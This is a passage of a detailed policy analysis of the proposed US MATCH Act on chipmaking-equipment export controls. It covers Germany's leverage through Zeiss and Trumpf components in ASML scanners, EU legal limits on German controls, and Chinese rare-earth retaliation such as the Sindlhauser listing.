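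The exemption seems to have survived so far. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and that November it suspended the change for a year as part of a truce with Beijing. The change concerned Chinese buyers and did not affect the exempt countries. The April and June 2026 drafts of the MATCH Act mention "removing existing license exemptions" for allied countries as one way to apply pressure, which would make little sense if the exemptions had already ended.

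### Three versions of the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would put a deadline on this exemption. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors from both parties. It is the strictest version of the bill. The same month he offered the Foreign Affairs Committee a rewritten bill, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June he proposed adding another version to the annual defence bill, in the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

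All three have the same basic mechanism. American agencies list the most important Chinese factories and the equipment that China cannot make in quantity and at comparable quality. They then ask allied governments to apply export controls to both. When the deadline passes, the agencies must either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has complied or name those that have not. The Commerce Department must then extend American controls to goods from the named countries.

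| | April bill | Committee substitute | June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, extendable by 90 | 240 days, extendable by 60 | 240 days, extendable by 60 |
| Licence applications for key equipment | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Components | Covered | Covered; optics and lasers named for review | Covered; optics and lasers named for review |
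| Servicing in China | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence |
| Chinese toolmakers | Cut off, along with their partners | Cut off | Should not benefit from allied components |
| Germany named | No | No | No |

Most news coverage gives a 150-day deadline, but the House texts have allowed 240 days since April. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) still gave 150 days in November, citing the Senate sponsors. If the president signed the measure on 31 December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the 240-day deadline on 28 August, or 27 October with an extension.

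Components matter most for Germany. The April bill presumes that everything in the US entry 3B001 is covered, including components, so it would cover EUV mirrors. It also covers every immersion scanner "regardless of overlay", which removes the distinction that the Dutch and European lists are based on. The substitute requires the agencies to assess a list of parts that includes "optics, and lasers". If they leave one of these parts off the final list, they must explain their method and certify that the government has no information suggesting the part belongs there, which would make it hard to exempt Zeiss.

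The same list names some radio frequency power generators and their matching networks, which Trumpf makes. They power the plasma in etching and deposition machines. Chinese toolmakers have an obvious use for these generators today, but not for EUV drive lasers, so Trumpf could lose more business from restrictions on the generators than from restrictions on the lasers.

**Chinese toolmakers** receive harsher treatment than most chip factories. The April bill names ten of them, including SMEE, and classes the facilities of any toolmaker headquartered in China as "covered". It also covers those of anyone with a joint venture or research agreement with such a toolmaker. Read literally, that clause has no geographical limit, so a laboratory in Jena that once signed a research contract with SMEE could count as a covered facility. The substitute drops the research partners but keeps every Chinese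 toolmaker, so Yuliangsheng and Aishengna would fall under it without being named.

If Germany failed to comply, the Commerce Department would have to prohibit the export of any "applicable item" from Germany to these companies. All three texts define the term as anything that is or can be made subject to US export law, including foreign goods containing a chip presumed to be American-made. The term covers more than chip equipment, so a Zeiss microscope or a Trumpf sheet-metal cutter would qualify if the customer was a Chinese toolmaker.

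The April texts define **servicing** broadly, to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance". The original bill banned servicing outright, and the English-language press often reports it that way. The later versions require a licence, but the agencies must certify to Congress that they review servicing applications by the same standard as exports, which is a presumption of denial.

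The texts point to General Prohibition 10 as a way to reach a German engineer in a Chinese factory. This existing US rule bars people from servicing or otherwise dealing with an item they know is involved in a violation. The engineer's nationality would not matter.

### What Germany would have to do

None of the texts names an ally. An "allied supplier country" is any country, other than China and a few other adversaries, that produces key equipment, and the April definitions of such equipment include components. Germany qualifies through Zeiss alone. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's primary targets, which surely reflects the sponsors' intentions. The agencies would still have to certify Germany separately, and Dutch compliance would not help Germany.

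Germany already meets part of the standard because it requires a license to export EUV mirrors and drive lasers to China. BAFA, the German export control agency, could adopt a presumption of denial for these licenses without a new law.

Two other demands would be much harder to meet. Germany would have to require licences for a vast range of unlisted goods whenever the customer was a Chinese toolmaker or advanced chip factory, and it would also have to require them for servicing. The EU regulation allows national lists of goods, but a rule based mainly on the customer does not fit that model well, and the German rules on technical assistance cover only weapons and military uses. The German government would probably want to act through the EU. But even the 2026 update of the EU list, which made ordinary additions, took most of a year, and the later versions of the bill would allow 240 days.

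American supervision would continue even after an ally complied. Once Washington had lifted its controls, it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own. The later versions add "including through licensing administration policies or practices". American officials would presumably ask to see some of BAFA's unpublished decisions, or would judge German practice by what was found in Chinese factories.

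Under the substitute and the June amendment, the Commerce Department would write to the chief executives of firms that make key equipment and components in allied countries, setting out their legal obligations and the penalties. These letters could be the most awkward part for Zeiss and Trumpf, because their heads would then have formal notice of an American rule that their own government had declined to adopt.

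### Where the bill stands

The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk, which calls it Congress's first major attempt to write export controls into law. Until now, presidents and their agencies have set such controls and could relax them in a trade deal. All the House texts expire five years after enactment, so ChinaTalk overstates the permanence of the new controls when it describes them as almost immutable.

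By late November negotiators in Washington were discussing whether to put the MATCH Act into the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year. If they did, a lawmaker who dislikes the MATCH Act would have to oppose the whole defence act to stop it. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, told parliament that the link to the defence act had greatly increased the chance of adoption, and that removing that link was now his main priority (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Stanciuc reports that allegations of Chinese espionage surrounding the American chip designer Nvidia have also won the MATCH Act support.

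The Match Act had not become law as of 7 December 2026. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reports that Congress was due to vote on it later that month, while Republicans still held both houses. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, was cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington lobbying against the bill. He was to leave on Wednesday 9 December, according to trend.at's *Niederländischer Minister will ASML-Beschränkung verhindern* (2026).

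### Berlin takes a side

The Dutch first tried conciliation. In June, Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI, in the same week that he lobbied Congress against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). His government hoped that joining would show Congress it was a reliable partner, but the bill still advanced.

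In November, however, a foreign ministry spokesperson told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", and Sjoerdsma took his complaint to parliament on the 26th. He said he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. Ma (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* that if this failed, he would ask Washington not to enforce the law and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

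EU trade ministers met in Brussels on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, according to a POLITICO report summarized in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

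Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, and the Chinese government welcomes disputes between Washington and its allies. But the German news agency dpa-AFX, in a report carried by BÖRSE ONLINE, independently confirms Šefčovič's statement and the exchange with Greer. The list of five countries rests on Xinhua's account of POLITICO's reporting, but it is plausible because Sjoerdsma had already named Germany as a partner in the effort.

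This is the clearest public position Germany has taken on American chip controls, after it gave no real answer in 2024. But Germany objected only to another country deciding for it, and did not commit to any particular decision of its own. Neither account quotes a German minister, so it is unclear whether Germany also dislikes the substance of the controls. Germany could accept the closer coordination "on an equal footing" that Šefčovič offered without contradicting itself.

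Zeiss has also objected. Xinhua paraphrased the company as warning that the American measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech firms and could disrupt global chip supply chains. Neither account of the meeting includes a statement from Trumpf.

European political opposition to the bill kept growing in December. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" at a meeting in Paris with President Emmanuel Macron, who said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense* (Chen, 2026) cites Reuters for both remarks. Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

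### Whether the bill would close the gaps

The sponsors argue that American companies obey stricter rules than their foreign competitors. A Chinese factory that cannot buy an American tool may buy a Japanese or European one, so the American firm loses the sale and China still gets its equipment. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, a sponsor complains that the present arrangement "puts American companies last". In the Office of Congressman Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, House cosponsor Jefferson Shreve argues on security grounds that differences between allies create openings for China.

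The European rules have such gaps, including for NXT:1970i and 1980i lenses and for advice given in person. Šefčovič therefore overstated the case when he said that the EU and its members had effective controls with "no leakage".

The bill is less suited to stopping the trade in used parts that supplied the Shenzhen prototype. On paper it goes further than German law, because American controls also apply to transfers within China, such as one Chinese firm selling a used lens to another. But a Chinese company with no American business has little to fear from a Commerce Department fine. The sponsors would rely mostly on penalties to deter foreign suppliers, but others are auctioning the old scanners.

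The texts forbid the Commerce Department to extend the deadline in a way that would harm the "technology leadership" of American companies relative to allied ones. This commercial motive is unlikely to reassure Berlin, and a German official who already suspected Washington of mixing security with industrial policy could cite the clause as evidence.

European governments' main objection is sovereignty, and changing the list of controlled goods would not easily resolve it. A BAFA official weighs each application against German security interests. If the Commerce Department could reimpose its own controls whenever it disliked the outcome, that judgement would depend on American approval. The sponsors reply, correctly, that the bill starts with diplomacy and lets an ally keep its own licensing if it adopts equivalent rules, as the Dutch did in 2024. But the ally has no say in what counts as equivalent.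 CEPA's *The MATCH Act and Multilateral Cooperation* describes a more basic problem. The policy needs the Netherlands, Germany and Japan to share Washington's view of the threat, but Europeans see Russia as the main threat.

The cost would fall first on ASML. JP Morgan cut its forecast for the company's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expects the bill to dry up Chinese demand for older tools, Darroch reports. Zeiss would lose sales too, since it makes the lens for every immersion scanner ASML sells. Booming demand for EUV would offset some of the loss, but it couldn't quickly offset all of it, because a workshop that makes lenses can't easily switch to making the mirrors that EUV machines use.

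ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, agrees with Zeiss's Rohmund that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML has Chinese revenue to protect, but the argument is somewhat persuasive for complete scanners. A Chinese factory that can still buy from ASML has little reason to accept a worse machine from Aishengna, and a ban would give Aishengna customers who could not buy elsewhere.

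This argument is much weaker for components. Chinese scanner makers already have state money and a promised market, but they lack good optics. The MATCH Act would slow them down by denying them lenses and mirrors, but it would also help them find buyers by denying their customers ASML's scanners. The bill would change little in practice for EUV mirrors and drive lasers, because no Chinese firm is known to be buying them from Germany now.

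## Could German controls replace or reinforce Dutch ones?

German controls on parts could replace or reinforce the Dutch control on machines. If the Dutch government ever allowed the sale of an EUV scanner to China, the German government could block it by withholding the scanner's mirrors or laser. German controls could also reinforce the Dutch one by stopping German goods that would reach China without passing through ASML. The case for reinforcement is much stronger, because BAFA can only control goods when they leave the EU, and most German EUV parts leave the EU only inside a Dutch machine.

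Replacement works only if four things are true:

- no EUV scanner can work without German parts;
- Germany can lawfully withhold those parts;
- it can withhold them from machines bound for China without stopping the rest;
- China cannot get the parts, or something equivalent, elsewhere.

### A hold that weakens once the machine is built

The argument's premise is sound, because ASML cannot currently build an EUV scanner without Zeiss and Trumpf. But a German refusal to export parts would affect only scanners that ASML had not finished. By the time the German government heard that the Dutch had licensed a scanner for China, its mirrors could already be in Veldhoven, and a refusal would stop the next scanner instead.

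A Chinese factory would need replacement collector mirrors for as long as it ran the machine, which would give Germany some control over a finished scanner. But ASML could send the spares through Veldhoven too, so Germany would face the same legal problem with them as with the original mirrors.

China also lacks other sources for these parts, and that will probably remain true longer for mirrors than for lasers. This matters less here than it seems to, because a scanner from ASML would arrive with a full set of German parts, so China would not need another source.

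### What EU law would let Germany withhold

Germany does not require a licence to ship mirrors and lasers to Veldhoven. To restrict these shipments, the German government would have to issue an emergency order under section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act and defend it under EU law. Two old judgments of the EU's Court of Justice suggest how the court might rule.

In *Richardt* (1991), a French firm was sending Moscow a machine for making memory circuits. After a flight was cancelled, the machine had to leave through Luxembourg instead of Paris, and Luxembourg customs seized it. The court held that Luxembourg could require its own permit for strategic goods in transit, even though they already had French papers, because public security includes a state's external security.

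In *Hedley Lomas* (1996), the court ruled against Britain, which had refused permits to export live sheep to Spain because it believed that Spanish slaughterhouses were ignoring an EU rule on stunning animals. The court said that where the EU has already set common rules, a member state may not block trade with another because it distrusts how the other applies them.

A German ban on mirror deliveries to ASML in Veldhoven looks more like Britain's ban on live sheep exports to Spain, which the EU's Court of Justice ruled unlawful, than Luxembourg's decision to stop a machine at its airport. That machine was leaving the European Community, which had no common system for dual-use exports at the time. Germany would be blocking a delivery between two member states because it disagreed with a decision that the dual-use regulation assigns to the Dutch. German lawyers could reply that the EU treaties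 leave national security to each member state, and a court might take that argument seriously for EUV machines because they are so important. But it would still ask why Germany had to stop a Dutch factory when it could have tried to persuade the Dutch government.

The EU could remove the obstacle by adding EUV optics and drive lasers to Annex IV, the short list of goods that need a licence even inside the EU. Every delivery to Veldhoven would then need BAFA's approval, and BAFA could attach conditions. The Dutch government would strongly oppose this, since it would give Berlin a veto over what ASML, the most valuable company in the Netherlands, can build.

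### Why Germany cannot single out the Chinese machine

Even with a perfect legal right to withhold parts, Germany would struggle to aim it. Zeiss makes mirrors for a model of scanner, not for a particular customer, and ASML decides which machine goes where. Suppose ASML needs $N$ sets of mirrors in a year, Germany withholds $w$ of them, and ASML wants to send $c$ scanners to China. The number it can still send is:

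$$\min(c,\ N - w)$$

If Germany withheld one set of mirrors to stop ASML from sending a scanner to China, ASML would decide which customer went without. ASML expected to ship 60 standard EUV scanners in 2026. If one of those were for China, ASML could build 59, still send one to China, and leave a customer in Taiwan or South Korea one scanner short. ASML might well drop the Chinese order instead to protect its largest customers, but Germany could be certain of stopping that scanner only by withholding all 60 sets.

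Tracking mirrors by serial number would not help, because ASML could promise to keep a particular set out of scanners for China and then use another set without breaking that promise. Only a promise to send no EUV scanners to China would be useful, and that would duplicate the Dutch control on the machines in a private contract.

American law handles this better because it can restrict a foreign machine that contains an American part. In February 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress urged the administration to press allies for tighter controls and, if that failed, to consider banning American components from key tools "destined to China", according to a letter quoted by Tom's Hardware. Such a ban would apply to any China-bound scanner with an American part. It would be a serious threat to ASML, whose machines depend on sophisticated components that only American firms make, as Chris McGuire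 of the Council on Foreign Relations told a House subcommittee (McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*). Washington can also set terms for American parts before they reach Veldhoven, because they cross a customs border on the way. German parts do not cross a customs border, and no German rule applies to them once they are built into a Dutch machine.

### If The Hague licensed a scanner and Berlin objected

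German controls would matter as a replacement for Dutch ones only if a Dutch government loosened its own, for example by allowing ASML to send one EUV scanner to a Chinese chipmaker in 2027 out of anger at American pressure. Nothing in current Dutch policy suggests that it will.

**Consultation** would come first, if Berlin found out in time. The regulation requires member states to tell each other about refusals, but not about every application, so German officials might learn of the deal from Zeiss or a newspaper. They could then ask The Hague to refuse or revoke the licence, but the Dutch could go ahead after at most 10 working days of talks.

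Germany could cause a further delay if the scanner left the EU through a German airport. A member state may hold licensed goods leaving the EU through its territory if it suspects that the licensing authority overlooked something relevant or that circumstances have changed. The hold lasts 10 working days, or 30 in exceptional cases, and ends if the Dutch stand by their decision. ASML could avoid it by flying the scanner from Amsterdam.

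**A legal order** would do more but cause much more harm. The German government could use section 6 to forbid Zeiss to deliver EUV mirrors until ASML gave up the Chinese sale. ASML would go to court, and the Dutch government would probably complain to the European Commission. Because ASML holds few spare mirrors, scanners for Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would fall behind schedule long before a final judgment. This would hurt the countries whose lead over China Germany wanted to protect, and both sides would know Germany could not keep it up for long.

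Informal pressure on the two firms would attract less attention than a formal order but would conflict with their contracts. Zeiss could hardly stop deliveries to ASML, its only lithography customer, at a minister's informal request. A formal order would be easier for Zeiss because it would provide a legal excuse. Trumpf depends less on ASML, but it has also promised to deliver. Ministers might get further by asking both firms to stay out of the Chinese project, for instance by sending no engineers to help install or repair the machine. That could delay the scanner's start, especially if something went wrong with the laser, but would not keep it out of China.

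Germany's most effective move would probably be to ask the United States to act. The Commerce Department could withdraw the Dutch exemption from the Foreign Direct Product Rule and claim jurisdiction over the scanner because of the chips inside it. Germany would then be asking for the same power it objected to in November 2026, when it backed the Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act.

### What a machine control leaves open

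The Dutch licence requirement covers goods and technology that leave the Netherlands, and exports by firms established there. It does not cover a German firm's sale from Oberkochen to Shanghai, which only BAFA can license. It also keeps scanners away from chipmakers but does not stop another company from trying to build a competing scanner. Such a company needs parts and people who understand them, and Germany has some of the best of both.

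American officials have tried to deal with this by putting most Chinese makers of chip equipment on the Entity List, which stops American firms from selling them components. McGuire told the subcommittee that allied governments have no equivalent rule. Their firms can sell parts freely in China unless the parts are specially designed for tools that the ally controls for all of China. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) sorts export controls into list-based, end-user, end-use and services controls. The American rule on Chinese toolmakers is an end-user control, whereas Germany relies mainly on list-based controls.

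At the same hearing, Dean Ball, who had helped to draft the Trump administration's AI plan, testified that American and allied firms may sell China some subcomponents "even of EUV lithography machines" (Ball 2025, *Export Control Loopholes*). He names no parts, but the remark fits ordinary ones that an EUV machine shares with many other machines, such as pumps, valves, motors and sensors. It cannot mean Zeiss's projection mirrors or Trumpf's complete drive laser, both of which needed a German licence.

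*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, uses Zeiss to illustrate why parts matter. According to the report, Chinese toolmakers have looked for novel but less efficient solutions because they lack comparable optics. A German refusal to sell them optics would therefore target a real weakness, but it is less clear how often Germany could refuse.

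### If a Chinese toolmaker ordered German parts

Shanghai Aishengna needs a projection lens for every immersion scanner it builds. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so to buy lenses from Germany, Shanghai Aishengna would need either another German supplier or a change in Zeiss's policy.

If the lens is for a scanner with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, the EU list (Annex I) covers it and BAFA can refuse an export licence. But a new Chinese scanner may well be less accurate. If its overlay were 3 nanometres, for example, neither the scanner nor a lens specially designed for it would be on the EU list, even if the lens were as good as the one in ASML's best immersion model. BAFA could not rely on the Dutch list either, because it stops at 2.40 nanometres.

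Aishengna could also improve the rest of the scanner after the lens arrived, and might eventually meet the 1.50-nanometre test with a German lens that needed no licence when it was shipped. BAFA could argue that the firm had designed the lens for the better scanner all along, but it would need evidence of that plan. The list is therefore least effective at restricting beginners, who have the most to gain from a good lens.

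Germany could close this gap by listing lenses by their performance, as Annex I already does for powerful lasers. A national entry for any 193-nanometre projection lens with a numerical aperture above 1 would cover every immersion lens, regardless of the scanner it was meant for. The entry would not affect deliveries to ASML if Germany kept its exemption for goods that another member state will process.

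Now suppose a Chinese EUV team orders laser modules. BAFA could refuse a powerful pulsed amplifier under the nuclear entry, without considering lithography. An industrial laser for cutting metal would be harder to block because it usually needs no licence. Yet developers built early EUV drive lasers partly from modified industrial lasers, using their gas tubes as amplifiers. A team that bought several would save some work, though it would still have to learn how to produce the short pulses and keep reflections out of the amplifiers. BAFA would have little reason to examine the sale closely unless it knew who the buyer was.

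| Chinese toolmaker's order | Does it need a BAFA licence? | Where else could the buyer go? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV projection mirrors | Yes | No known commercial supplier |
| Lens for an immersion scanner with overlay up to 1.50 nm | Yes | Used ASML scanners; Nikon, if Japan agreed |
| The same lens for a scanner with overlay of 1.50 to 2.40 nm | If BAFA invokes the Dutch list | The same |
| The same lens for a less accurate scanner | Only with evidence of military use, or by a section 6 order | The same |
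| Pulsed carbon dioxide amplifier above 500 W | Yes, if its wavelength and pulses also match the entry | Possibly Japanese or Chinese makers |
| Industrial carbon dioxide laser of a few kilowatts | Usually not | Several countries, including China |

If Germany refused to export the more ordinary parts, buyers would often just order them from another country. McGuire says that Japan and the United States are the largest suppliers of subsystems for chip equipment, and that toolmakers often design a machine to accept competing products from several vendors. If a German firm could not deliver a power supply or a vacuum pump, a Japanese firm might. Germany can achieve something by itself only where the buyer has no good alternative, which for lithography mostly means optics.

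German refusals would also do little about the chips China makes today on its existing DUV machines. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) projects that those machines could print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. Because they already have their lenses, their future depends more on whether ASML keeps repairing and upgrading them, and McGuire thinks China probably could not keep them running without ASML's help. The Dutch government has much more say over that support than the German government does. German controls would matter more in the 2030s, if China tried to replace ASML's machines with its own.

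### The dispute over controls on parts

Supporters of component controls differ over which parts to include. The letter from Congress asked for controls on everything "that China cannot produce indigenously". That test is sensible because it selects the parts whose denial would hurt China. In lithography, it would put EUV mirrors near the top of the list. But somebody would have to keep checking what China can make, which is often secret. The Select Committee proposes regularly asking the equipment industry which components are critical and letting companies reply in confidence. Companies know this better than officials do, but they have an incentive to avoid answers that would reduce their sales.

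The main argument against such controls is that they push buyers to find ways to do without the seller. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad, unilateral American restrictions have "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools. Chinese firms now worry that they could lose access to any American supplier, so they have begun to design American products out of their factories, including some that the rules did not cover.

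The Select Committee replies that China had decided to build its own scanners long before broad equipment controls began. A 2015 state roadmap called for a Chinese immersion scanner by 2025 and an EUV scanner by 2030, and the controls came years later. The committee also suspects that more money from Beijing would not speed up China's toolmakers much, because they already have as much as they can usefully spend. The toolmakers' structure supports at least the claim that China decided early. The state-owned group SiCarrier's subsidiaries include Yuliangsheng, which builds scanners, and ZETOP, which makes optical machinery, so China was already working on the lens along with the machine.

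Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different goods. A Chinese factory that uses German power supplies can switch to a Chinese brand, and fear of a cut-off gives it a reason to tolerate the new product's early faults. German suppliers would then lose the business permanently. Chinese scanner makers already can't openly buy German EUV mirrors, so a firm refusal to supply them would do little to speed up the switch to Chinese products. A sweeping ban on German parts for Chinese toolmakers could speed up that switch a great deal, much of it outside lithography.

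Refusing to sell lithography optics to Aishengna might even help Zeiss's sales, because some of Aishengna's customers would instead buy from ASML, which uses Zeiss optics, where Dutch export controls allow it.

Acting alone would be expensive for Germany when a part has several suppliers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, called American toolmakers the "biggest losers" of the chip war because Dutch and Japanese rivals faced looser rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024). Sales figures support his claim. McGuire cites the Select Committee's finding that, between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers to which American firms could not freely sell. Their total revenue from China grew by only half. If Germany restricted ordinary parts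 and Japan did not, German suppliers could face the same disadvantage as the American toolmakers.

### Rare earths and the Sindlhauser case

Beijing could also punish companies that have nothing to do with the goods Germany refuses to export. In 2026 it showed how easily it could do this to a small German firm in ASML's supply chain.

On 24 July, China's commerce ministry put 14 European companies on its export control list, including Rheinmetall, an arms maker, and Sindlhauser Materials, a Bavarian supplier of coating materials. The listing bars Chinese exporters from selling them dual-use goods. These goods include rare earth metals, and China does 91% of the world's refining of the major ones (S&P Global, *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026)). The ban also applies to foreign firms that pass on such goods from China, and the ministry ordered deliveries already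 under way to stop at once (*China fügt 14 EU-Unternehmen zu Exportkontrollliste hinzu* (2026)).

Sindlhauser got nearly all its rare earths from China. According to 观察者网's *欧盟找上中方* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, people familiar with the case said in October that the company could close within months. The German and Bavarian governments had begun helping it look for other suppliers, recycle material and find money. Nieuws.nl's *EU onderhandelt met China over ASML-toeleverancier* (2026) calls the firm an important supplier to ASML. None of the accounts explains what Sindlhauser supplies or whether ASML could get it elsewhere.

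The ministry said it was responding to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia's war in Ukraine. Chip controls did not cause this, so the case is evidence of what Beijing can do but does not prove that it would do the same if Germany restricted lens exports.

The choice of target worried German officials most. Since 2025, foreign companies that want Chinese rare earths have had to tell Beijing who their customers are and how they use the material, and to send photographs of the finished product. Officials told Bloomberg that these applications had allowed China to identify a small Bavarian firm as a supplier to ASML. The German government has no comparable information about its own industry. It would also need this information to control components effectively, since BAFA cannot restrict a critical part if it does not know who makes it.

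The EU tried to resolve this through a swap, which its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, discussed in Beijing in early October. The EU would lift restrictions on one Chinese company, and China would then release Sindlhauser. On 26 November the EU removed Yusha Group from its Russia-related list. The Chinese commerce ministry welcomed the decision and said it was reviewing requests from European firms to come off China's list, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026). Xinhua names none of those firms and mentions no swap, but the order of events fits the deal that Bloomberg described. Some European officials disliked the idea because they feared that other listed companies would want the same treatment, and that a rescued firm would have less reason to find suppliers outside China.

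Large companies have more protection. S&P Global reported that Rheinmetall, which is on the same list, expected no significant effect because it had stocks and alternative suppliers. ASML is exposed to rare-earth controls because the light source in an EUV machine needs at least two rare-earth compounds, according to Caixin Global (2025). When China announced an earlier round of controls in October 2025, ASML's finance chief said the company and its suppliers had enough material for "the next couple of months", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. That would probably cover a short dispute but might not cover a long one.

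Zeiss and Trumpf are exposed to different degrees. The July listing also covers molybdenum, which makes up half of the coating on every EUV mirror, but the mirrors need very little of it. On a mirror half a metre across, 50 layers of molybdenum, each about 2.8 nanometres thick, weigh roughly 0.3 grams in total. Coating machines waste much more than that, but a supplier could still carry a year's supply in a suitcase.

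Trumpf is more exposed to Chinese retaliation. Its EUV drive laser amplifies light in carbon dioxide, but many of its industrial lasers use crystals containing the rare earths yttrium and ytterbium. China has controlled yttrium since April 2025 and had planned to add ytterbium on 10 November 2026, after a year's delay. If Germany refused lithography exports, China could retaliate by restricting the rare earths used in the lasers that bring in most of Trumpf's laser revenue.

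Leaving chip policy to the Dutch might not protect Germany from Chinese retaliation. In October 2025, after the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, Beijing blocked exports of the company's chips from China. German carmakers and their suppliers faced shortages, even though the German government had not made the decision to intervene.

Whether Germany restricts exports publicly or privately may matter as much as which exports it restricts. BAFA does not publish its decisions, so it could turn down a Chinese toolmaker's order for a listed lens without publicly provoking Beijing. A lasting fix for the gaps in controls on unlisted lenses and ordinary parts would need a published rule, which Beijing might learn of in advance. According to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*, the EU and China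 agreed during the Sindlhauser talks to warn each other of future export restrictions. If Berlin proposed an EU-wide control on lenses, Chinese toolmakers could have time to place their orders before it took effect.
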